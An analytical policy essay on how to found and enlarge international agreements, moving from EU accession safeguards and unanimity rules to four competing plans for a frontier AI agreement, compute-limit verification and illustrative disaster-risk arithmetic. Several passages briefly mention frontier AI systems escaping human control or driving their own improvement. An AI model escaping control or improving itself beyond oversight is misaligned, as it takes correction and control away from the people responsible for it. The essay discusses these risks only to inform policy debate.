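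On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to deal with this through the accession treaties. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) describes stronger safeguards against "serious backsliding" after entry, including that other member states could suspend a new member's voting rights in the Council in the worst cases. SkopjeDiem's *EC Proposes Qualified Majority for Cluster Talks* (2026) adds that new members would face 15 years of monitoring and could not block later candidates over bilateral disputes.

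Earlier safeguard clauses expired much sooner. CeSPI, an Italian research institute, notes that the clauses on the internal market and judicial cooperation applied for three years after accession. Such clauses had expired by the time Orbán's government took office, six years after Hungary joined. CeSPI also reports strong opposition to suspending new members' funds or votes.

These terms appeal to existing members because they can write them while applicants still need their consent. The safeguards would bind only the countries that accept them on joining, so they would not constrain a founder or an earlier entrant that changed course. A long probation could also create the resentment it is meant to guard against if voters in the new states come to see themselves as second-class members.

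Other proposals would divide membership into stages. In 2021, a group of researchers at the European Policy Centre in Belgrade and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels proposed that candidates should gain funds and a part in the institutions as they reform. In a 2023 version, they proposed that new members should at first have no veto. Subotić, a member of that group, argues in *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026) that safeguards could let newcomers in without undue delay and still restrain them once the entry conditions no longer apply.

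The New Union Post's *The EU's idea behind the new model of gradual integration* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's version, candidates would join selected EU programmes and agencies before accession. The Union could withdraw this access if a country reversed its reforms. Candidates would get some benefits earlier and existing members would keep control of the decisions, but a candidate that already has much of the market access it wants may have less reason to complete difficult reforms.

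For Ukraine, the Commission also suggested limits on farm support and on market access for sensitive agricultural products. These limits resemble the terms of the 2004 enlargement, when existing members protected their farmers and workers from the new members. Ukraine's farm sector is far larger than that of any recent entrant, so the dispute is partly about money, and better voting rules would not resolve it.

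The remaining proposals concern vetoes. Each candidate needs at least 39 unanimous decisions to open six clusters and close 33 chapters, plus those that start and finish the talks. The Commission wants majority voting for these intermediate steps. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, supported the idea in June (Tadeo and Jones, 2026, *Costa backs simpler EU accession rules ahead of Western Balkans summit*). Any member could still veto a country's final accession, but could no longer extract a concession at every stage.

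Reducing vetoes inside the Union would matter more for depth. In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) repeated its view that unanimity becomes harder to reach as membership grows and that governments should reconsider it in key areas. The October package again recommended "passerelle" clauses, which let governments move a subject from unanimity to majority voting without a new treaty. It named sanctions, tax fraud and energy taxes. Euronews' *EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants fewer commissioners, and that diplomats thought national governments were unlikely to agree.

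The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Enlargement* notes that using a passerelle clause requires unanimity and that national parliaments must not object. A government that wants to keep its veto can therefore block the change. The 1998 paper predicts that reluctant members will resist a switch to a stricter voting rule, but in the EU they resist a switch to a looser one, because the Union starts from unanimity.

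If members do want the change, they have a reason to make it before enlarging, because twenty-seven governments must agree to it now and more than thirty would have to agree later. But existing members can also use unfinished reform as an excuse to postpone enlargement indefinitely, even for candidates that meet the conditions.

EU leaders discussed the package on 15 October but did not adopt it. Europa Press' *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026) reports that they only took note of it and removed from their draft statement the aim of closing all of Montenegro's chapters by the end of the year. According to DTT-NET's *EU leaders task officials with shaping enlargement 'proposals'* (2026), they asked their governments to review the proposals.

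The accession talks have moved faster than the reforms. According to *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (The New Union Post, 2 December 2026), further decisions that month could improve the prospects of Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine. Montenegro has only about 620,000 people, so its entry would hardly affect the Union's budget or majority votes, but under the present rules it would gain the same veto as Germany.

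## Who would found a frontier AI agreement

Two countries own most of the hardware behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from the first report of a United Nations scientific panel. The founders of an agreement could be both countries, the United States without China, a group of states that includes neither, or every state at once. Each option now has supporters.

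| Founders | What members would have to do | Who decides | How others join | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Stop training above a computing limit and accept inspection | A council of the two, which can expand | In return for benefits, or under pressure | A research institute's draft. The two governments have agreed only to talk and to set up an incident channel |
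| United States and other democracies | Share chips with members, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules | Each government for itself | By meeting the coalition's standards | A company head's proposal. A related supply-chain declaration has 24 signatories and is not binding |
| Middle powers | Accept controls at home and penalise any state that keeps racing | Members together, at red lines fixed in advance | By accepting the same controls | A research proposal |
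| All UN members | Nothing binding | Nobody, since the forum only discusses | They already belong | One session held, one more due in May 2027 |

The first three plans would start with a few states and add more later, as in sequential construction. But in the 1998 argument, founders are chosen by how much cooperation they want, and these plans mostly use other criteria. The first would start with the two most powerful states, and the second with states chosen by their political system. The third comes closest to the 1998 rule, because its founders have little chance of winning an AI race and much to lose from one.

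### The United States and China first

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pact elsewhere, a third developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

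The main obligation is a limit on the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The draft suggests banning any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ban would limit new models to about a twentieth of that computation. Measured against what companies would otherwise do, this would be one of the deepest agreements any government has signed.

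To enforce the limit, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Anyone trying to reach the upper threshold in a month would have to hide nearly 400 chips, worth about $12 million. Intelligence agencies and police would look for such sites through sales records, electricity use and informants.

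Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation, so a limit on computing power alone would gradually lose its effect. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such work. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because someone can write a new algorithm in a notebook. Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their plan would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but that further progress in AI would weaken it.

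An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could add other states with significant power or influence over AI development. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. With two equal members, each could block the other, so in practice decisions would at first require unanimity.

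Other countries would join the coalition but not necessarily the council, which resembles the entry without votes discussed earlier. To attract them, the draft offers security and access to computing for permitted uses. States that refuse would first face export controls on chips, then sanctions and visa bans as well. If a country still kept working towards superintelligence, members could use other means to disrupt that work. An appendix sets out how the coalition would grow in stages.

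*The Coalition* (2025), an accompanying essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the institute's plan to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia or Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany. It prefers this comparison to nuclear non-proliferation, in which a few states keep the weapons they deny to others, because under the plan the superpowers would stop too. The examples show that rivals can cooperate against a common danger. They are weak evidence that the two superpowers will, because they include only coalitions that did form. Each of those coalitions also faced an enemy army, whereas members of an AI coalition would mainly have to restrain themselves. The essay concedes that the threat may not look clear or external enough, but expects it to become clearer with time.

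### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments have actually agreed to much less. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which lists the AI item alongside tariff cuts and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta.

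The American text is nearly identical, but it calls the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both versions. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026".

Neither version limits what either country may build or requires inspections. By the 1996 definition, their only depth is the communication itself, because without the channel the two governments might tell each other nothing about a dangerous incident. Such communication could still matter in a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

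Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further understanding on military AI. He said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision the technology makes and no autonomy for major military actions (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

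Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives a looser version, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate more about safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It mentions no agreement on weapons and no session of the new dialogue. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. A commitment that anyone could check would at least have to define a "major" action and what a human has to do to count as involved.

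The leaders also disagreed about regulation. Trump warned in Shenzhen that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the military understanding was unrelated to this competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, neither country could pursue such a lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

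### The United States and other democracies first

A second group of proposals would start an agreement without China. At the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, heads of AI companies called for a US-led coalition. France, which hosted the summit in Évian, had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other firms to a working lunch with the leaders.

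The leaders adopted nine declarations but no treaty. Their commitments on children's safety included age-appropriate chatbots and action against AI-generated abuse material. Other discussions of AI covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, even though officials had updated it the month before.

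In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies should form a coalition around shared values and bring in the rest of the world by making membership steadily more attractive and exclusion more damaging. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate tests for dangerous capabilities, defend one another against hostile uses of AI, and reject its use for repression.

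The coalition would start with democracies that already agree on these aims, then admit less similar countries that were ready to meet its standards. Ideally, every country would eventually join. This is close to sequential construction combined with the pressure on outsiders in Baldwin's domino theory, though here the pressure would come mainly from the need for chips.

Amodei says much less about how the members would decide. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which suggests that no vote could bind a government against its will. But a country could join only by meeting common standards, and someone would have to judge whether it had met them and whether it later broke them. Hungary's record in the European Union shows why founders should agree on how to make these judgments before they admit anyone.

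The United States, the coalition's likely leader, also lacks the binding rules it would spread. Amodei wants governments to require independent tests of powerful models and to be able to block unsafe ones. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but this is voluntary and the order rules out compulsory licensing. A coalition built on present American policy would tightly restrict access to chips but do little to regulate how members use them.

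Amodei's later essays add a separate approach to China. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Under Amodei's June proposal, China could have benefited only by meeting the coalition's standards, but from September he favoured negotiating with its government as it is.

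Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), keeps that position. He describes the third step as American coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and welcomes the incident channel agreed in September. He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, so his plan still excludes the halt in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Amodei also backs three bills on chip controls and argues that America's advantage over China leaves room for reasonable precautions.

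Most of the new material in November consists of proposals for American law, including compulsory risk assessments and a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In June, Amodei described the coalition as an international version of his domestic policies. If that still holds, membership would now require considerably more. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the result because chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, though the safety rules would bind Anthropic too.

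Pax Silica is the closest existing equivalent to this coalition. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its June 2026 summit, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, bringing the total to 24. It is growing in stages, but its founding declaration is not binding and deals with supply chains rather than the safety of AI models. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement in favour of economic growth through AI. The State Department has begun to offer grants of $1 million to $50 million for practical projects, starting with a system to speed chip and mineral shipments through Panama's ports.

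China is assembling a group as well. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, probably in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. A country that an American coalition turns away may therefore be able to join China's group instead, which would weaken the penalty for staying outside the coalition.

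### The objection to a closed coalition

Within days of Amodei's June plan, the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, published an objection to it, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). A biological weapon designed with the help of AI, or an AI system that escaped control, would threaten people inside and outside the coalition. Ryan argues that a closed group can provide neither verification, which requires access to the places where the risks are, nor legitimacy, which requires states to help write the rules they are expected to follow. Poorer countries are among the most exposed because their health systems and cyber defences are weak, yet Amodei's plan includes them only as recipients of benefits.

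Ryan contrasts this with the nuclear age, when governments built the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency to include rivals as well as friends. He acknowledges that inspection is difficult. Talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan sees this difficulty as a reason to start designing inspections early. He recommends a UN process on verifying frontier AI and a central role for the most exposed states in setting standards. He also argues that inspection should draw on experience with arms control, and that a body with wider membership than any coalition should be able to restrict the most dangerous systems.

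The best reply is that if three-quarters of the computing power is in the United States, a US-led coalition could inspect most of the world's largest AI systems without anyone else's consent. A universal body would have to wait for states that have almost nothing to inspect. The coalition could develop inspection methods on its own companies and offer those methods to other states later. Enforceable rules among willing states would also be better than a universal agreement that no leading developer would sign.

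Nuclear history gives some support to both sides. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, but China and France stayed out until 1992. Its members also relied on a much smaller club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began with seven exporting countries in 1975. A broad treaty and a narrow supply club can therefore work side by side. However, even the small club included the main rival, the Soviet Union. The reply handles verification within the coalition well but is weak on China's 15 percent, the gap Amodei's third step is supposed to fill. It does not answer the complaint about legitimacy.

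### Middle powers first

In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Alex Amadori and colleagues (2025) consider what middle powers, such as Japan, Germany or Canada, could do if neither superpower agrees to stop. These countries have too little computing power to win a race to superintelligence. If one superpower wins, they can only hope it will respect their independence, and if it loses control of its AI, they share the disaster. Amadori and colleagues conclude that middle powers should make a binding agreement among themselves and use it to deter everyone else from developing superintelligence.

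Under the proposal, members would accept controls on their own AI development, verified under rules like those in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. A state that kept developing more dangerous systems would face rising penalties, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the development as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence. This claim would go well beyond settled international law, since the UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack.

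The members would agree in advance on red lines and on how to respond if one is crossed, committing themselves to act at the same time. Without that commitment, each government would prefer the others to move first, because a middle power that imposed sanctions on the United States or China alone would invite retaliation and achieve little. Until enough states have joined, though, the early members would bear most of the risk.

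The proposal is the clearest case of planned growth among the four. Each new member adds to the market that a defiant state would lose access to, and outsiders, including the superpowers, can escape the penalties by accepting the same controls. The founders are meant to be the states with the strongest interest in a halt. Few of them were going to build dangerous systems anyway, so they would gain rather little from cooperating among themselves, unlike the committed states in the 1998 model. Nearly all the benefit would come from changing what outsiders do.

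A few middle powers have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms produce much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica at its launch, and the Netherlands joined in June 2026. The states best able to restrain the United States from outside are thus tying their chip industries more closely to it, and several also depend on it for defence. Pax Silica's declaration does not legally prevent them from changing course.

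### All states at once

The United Nations is following the inclusive route. Its General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, after governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups.

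Members have no duties under the Dialogue. It cannot adopt rules, so it needs no voting system. The Assembly's mandate excludes military uses of AI, and therefore the one subject on which the United States claims a substantive understanding with China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons and proposed a pledge on child safety at the opening, but these appeals to governments created no obligations.

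The consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions and gave a fair idea of what an agreement among all states would emphasise. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with infrastructure, skills and access to AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments have no frontier developers to regulate and are more worried about being left behind. At the session, the American delegate, a White House science adviser, stressed adoption and economic growth. The European Union called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

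The scientific panel has 40 members from all the UN's regions, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. In its first report, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel may still help a future agreement of any size, since governments that accept the same account of the risks have one less thing to negotiate. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which some participants already saw the report moving the UN debate beyond capacity-building and into safety.

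Every state already takes part in the Dialogue, so it could grow only in depth, and it has no plan or timetable for doing so. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The panel's report estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length will grow roughly three- to sixfold between the Dialogue's two sessions.

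## Whether the argument for starting small applies to frontier AI

The 1998 argument for starting small applies only where the founders gain something from cooperating alone, the excluded states' willingness to cooperate grows at a moderate speed, and the treaty must set one level of cooperation for all members. In frontier AI, an agreement to report accidents comes much closer to meeting these conditions than an agreement to stop development.

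### Are the committed states also the capable ones?

The United States and China own about nine-tenths of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so a founding group that included both could restrain most frontier development by itself. The middle powers have stronger reasons to want a halt, but they do little frontier development themselves.

The American government has not behaved like a committed founder. On 13 September 2026, President Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but worried about losing the lead over China, and argued that winning the competition would help with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two weeks later, just after Xi's state visit, he rejected working with China, telling reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to Reuters's *Trump says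 he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026).

Chinese officials have sounded keener on safety. 新华社's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) reports that in July Xi compared AI to a legendary horse that runs a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and called for it to run both fast and steadily. In November, 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, went much further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

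China looks more committed than the United States if judged by statements alone, but a country that is behind has a reason to favour limits, since the leader gives up the most under a common limit. Trump drew this conclusion when he complained that "they" wanted to stop American progress. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty. In the 1998 model, each state's position on a line depends on how much cooperation it wants. In AI, that position also depends on who is ahead, and China might want less cooperation if it took the lead.

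Supporters of a US-Chinese founding group reply that the two countries need not be equally convinced of the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines one of them being fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other having enough doubt to hesitate. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by both could attract nearly every other state. But they also wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist, and the statements of 2026 have not changed that. The states committed to a halt are not the ones capable of bringing it about.

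### Are reluctant states becoming more willing?

In the model, each reluctant state moves smoothly towards deeper cooperation, so founders can estimate when to admit it. States' willingness to cooperate on frontier AI changed much less regularly in 2026.

China's official concern has grown. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the dangers American researchers were warning about. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke 2026) describes an official Chinese safety framework that warns of AI progress speeding itself up. The *Qiushi* essay followed, and *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative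 outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

The American position was inconsistent. On 26 September Trump refused to put "brakes" on AI and likened warnings about it to climate change, which he calls a hoax (Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). In Shenzhen on 19 November he spoke against global rules, but the next day announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", which he did not describe.

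The American and Chinese positions may still be converging. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed only that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding that Bessent described two years later goes much further, if both governments hold to it, because it covers all military decisions made with AI.

But a government can become more afraid of AI without becoming more willing to accept a limit on it. 青原 wants both human control of AI and room for industry to experiment. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the research that Scher and colleagues would ban. In the United States, several company heads and members of Congress have called for a slower pace, but the president has refused. A forecast of either country's position therefore depends on which of these people will decide.

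Governments' preferences may also change suddenly. Within weeks of a serious accident, most governments could become willing to sign. They could then all sign together, and the founders of a small agreement would have gained little by going first. Without an accident, the reluctant states might never move far enough to join. Sequential construction works best when preferences converge steadily over several years, and little in the statements of 2026 suggests that they will.

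The founders might even slow the improvement in outsiders' preferences that they are waiting for. 青原 accuses unnamed countries of bypassing the United Nations to form "club-style small circles" and of splitting the AI supply chain with export controls. According to 青原, these moves have reduced trust between the major powers and held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay appeared in a party journal, which has an interest in blaming chip controls, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a closed coalition. But it casts some doubt on the model's assumption that outsiders' preferences will improve at the same rate whatever the founders do.

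### Is there time for gradual admission?

The European Community waited fifteen years before its first enlargement. An AI agreement that left out China would probably have much less time to expand, because Chinese developers are close behind American ones.

The easiest comparison uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese, while the best closed models are American. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, came out 3.4 months after the first closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index.

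Other estimates of the lag are longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private results may be more accurate. The trend is also uncertain. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag falling from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. None of these figures covers models that companies have built but not released.

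In the tariff example, the founders admitted the six applicants once the deciding applicant had moved seven-eighths of the way to its final position, which took 10.4 years. The next table shows how quickly preferences would have to change to reach the same point within shorter deadlines.

| Time before an outsider catches up | Share of the remaining distance that its preferences must cover |
|---|---|
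| 10.4 years, as in the tariff example | 18 percent a year |
| 2 years, for a third developer if the United States and China both stop | 65 percent a year |
| 10 months, the longest estimate of the Chinese lag | 19 percent a month |
| 3 months, roughly the lag on the Artificial Analysis index | 50 percent a month |

Government policy rarely moves fast enough to meet the deadlines in the last two rows. The deadlines are rough, since an outsider that has been copying the leaders might slow down once they stopped, and a lag on benchmarks doesn't predict who would build superintelligence. But if the United States and a few allies stopped without China, they could not count on having years to persuade China to stop too. The second row is more hopeful, because if the United States and China stopped first, they might have enough time to bring in the other countries one by one, especially with sanctions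 and offers of computing power.

Scher and colleagues also expect verification to become harder with delay, as chips spread and more countries learn to make them. A state that joins late may already have published models that nobody can withdraw. In the tariff example, by contrast, a late entrant lowers its tariff on the day it joins, and its earlier tariffs pose no continuing danger.

The shortage of time is another reason not to start with every country. 青原 complains that talks on a single global technical standard often take years, while AI changes from day to day. Two governments can agree faster than 193. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, grew to 24 signatories in about six months, though it required no binding commitments. A group can therefore start small and expand quickly, as long as it does not ask much of its members.

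### Must every member have the same limit?

Gilligan's objection to the 1998 argument was that founders need not exclude reluctant states if members can have different duties. A limit on AI training is one of the harder cases for this objection. In his pollution example, a partial cut by the reluctant state helps everyone because the harm depends on total pollution. If AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability, a partial cut in training that still lets one state pass that level may achieve almost nothing.

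The proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP leaves little room to give any member a higher limit. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the American model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both were near the frontier in 2025. A member with a limit five times higher than everyone else's could train either again.

The duties around the limit can vary much more. Inspections can take place where the chips are, so a country with no large computing clusters would have almost nothing to declare, while the United States and China would host most of the inspectors. Poorer members could pay less towards the system and receive access to computing power for permitted uses. 青原 rejects a single regulatory template and defends each country's right to choose rules that suit its conditions. The essay also calls for safety red lines that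 nobody may cross. One training limit with different national rules would fit both demands, although 青原 does not propose a limit.

Flexible duties are most useful for bringing in states with few chips, but a halt depends mainly on the states with many. Those states would resist the limit itself, which the founders cannot easily relax. For a halt, then, breadth and depth conflict, as the 1998 argument assumes.

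Breadth and depth conflict less over ordinary misuse. The harm from fraud and small cyberattacks adds up across many AI systems, much as pollution does. A reluctant state that adopted light rules against them would still reduce the total harm, and stricter members would have no reason to keep it out.

### Can founders keep the benefits to themselves?

A state has less reason to join an agreement if it gets the benefits anyway. The main benefit of a halt is a lower risk of disaster, and members cannot withhold that from anyone. An outsider would enjoy the extra safety and could also try to take the lead in AI development.

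Members could also refuse to sell outsiders advanced chips, which come from a short supply chain, as Amodei and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both propose. Members could limit access to their markets or to shared computing centres as well. These measures would put real pressure on a state that wanted to train its own frontier models.

It would matter less to the many states that only want to use AI, because they can download open-weight models that are a few months behind the frontier and run them on whatever chips they have. A government that an American coalition shut out could also turn to China, which is offering benefits of its own. At the July conference in Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and announced AI cooperation centres for regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian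 Nations.

The evidence from export controls is mixed. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and by some measures China's lag in AI has shrunk since 2024, though it might have vanished without the restrictions. But the restrictions have not yet made Beijing willing to accept American terms, and 青原 cites them as a reason for distrust.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that any incentives would be enough, because some governments and companies may believe so firmly in the rewards of superintelligence that no penalty would deter them. In its view, members would therefore have to make it impossible for anyone to develop superintelligence. That is a much harder task than the founders face in the 1998 model, where they only have to wait for outsiders to become willing to join.

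### When one outsider can cause the harm

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global problems by how states' efforts combine. For problems such as climate change, the total effort counts, while for weakest-link problems the result depends on the country that does least. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem because the disease could return to any country as long as it still circulated in another. Extra vaccination in Sweden could not make up for an outbreak in Somalia, which had the last natural case in 1977.

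For some of the dangers from AI, it matters little which country builds the system. A system that escaped human control, for example, might do damage worldwide. Deeper commitments among an agreement's members may then add very little safety if countries outside it can still build such systems.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose three states develop frontier AI, and each has some chance every year of causing a global disaster. Two of them adopt strict rules that reduce their risk to 0.1 percent each, while the third stays outside with a risk of 3 percent. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

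1 − 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.97 ≈ 3.2 percent

Now suppose that all three accept loose rules, which leave each of them with a risk of 1 percent. The chance becomes

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 3.0 percent

The shallow agreement is slightly safer than the deep one.

| Arrangement | Risk of each member | Risk of the outsider | Yearly risk in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, strict rules | 0.1% | 3% | 3.2% |
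| Two members, no risk at all | 0% | 3% | 3.0% |
| Two members, strict rules, more careful outsider | 0.1% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Three members, loose rules | 1% | No outsider | 3.0% |
| Three members, strict rules | 0.1% | No outsider | 0.3% |

Even if the two members removed their own risk completely, they would do no better than under the loose agreement. They would gain far more by persuading the outsider to cut its risk from 3 percent to 2 percent.

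The strict pair is safer only if the outsider's risk is below about 2.8 percent. For small risks, this limit is roughly three times each state's risk under loose rules minus twice each member's risk under strict ones, or 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.1 percent. A small change in the assumed risks can reverse the ranking. If each state's risk under loose rules were 1.2 percent instead of 1, the loose agreement would carry a total risk of about 3.6 percent, and the strict pair would be safer.

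The example also assumes that most of the danger lies outside the agreement, which may be wrong. If the two members were the leading developers and the third state was far behind, with a risk of only 0.5 percent, strict rules between the two would bring the total down to about 0.7 percent. An American-led coalition would cover roughly three-quarters of the computing power of the largest supercomputers, so its supporters can argue that its rules would reach most of the risk. That argument would be strong if China's capabilities were five years behind, but it is weak if they are three months behind.

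Eradicating smallpox was easier in one respect than halting AI would be, because the last countries with the disease wanted to be rid of it and richer countries were willing to help pay. A state that stays out of an AI halt may want the technology that the others have given up, and their restraint improves its chance of developing it first.

### What a small group can still build

The best reply to the weakest-link problem is that a small group may influence the outsider's later decisions. If the strict pair brings the third state under strict rules after three years, the chance of a disaster over ten years is about 11 percent, compared with 26 percent under loose rules that never change.

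The comparison is biased in favour of the strict pair because it leaves out the possibility that the loose agreement might tighten too. If the loose agreement reached the same strict standard after three years, its risk over the decade would be about 10.5 percent, slightly lower than the strict pair's 11.2 percent. In both cases, most of the benefit depends on how soon all three states adopt strict rules, so the choice between starting small and starting wide should depend on which gets them there faster.

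A small group could speed this up by making compliance easier to prove. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to large computing sites, which few governments would welcome. They want members to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that show what the chips are being used for, so that fewer visits are needed. If two or three states worked out these methods on their own companies, a later entrant could join without opening its data centres so widely, even if its attitude to AI had not changed.

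The history of smallpox somewhat supports this idea. Rich countries eliminated the disease decades before the rest of the world did, and a freeze-dried vaccine that survived hot climates later made a worldwide campaign practical.

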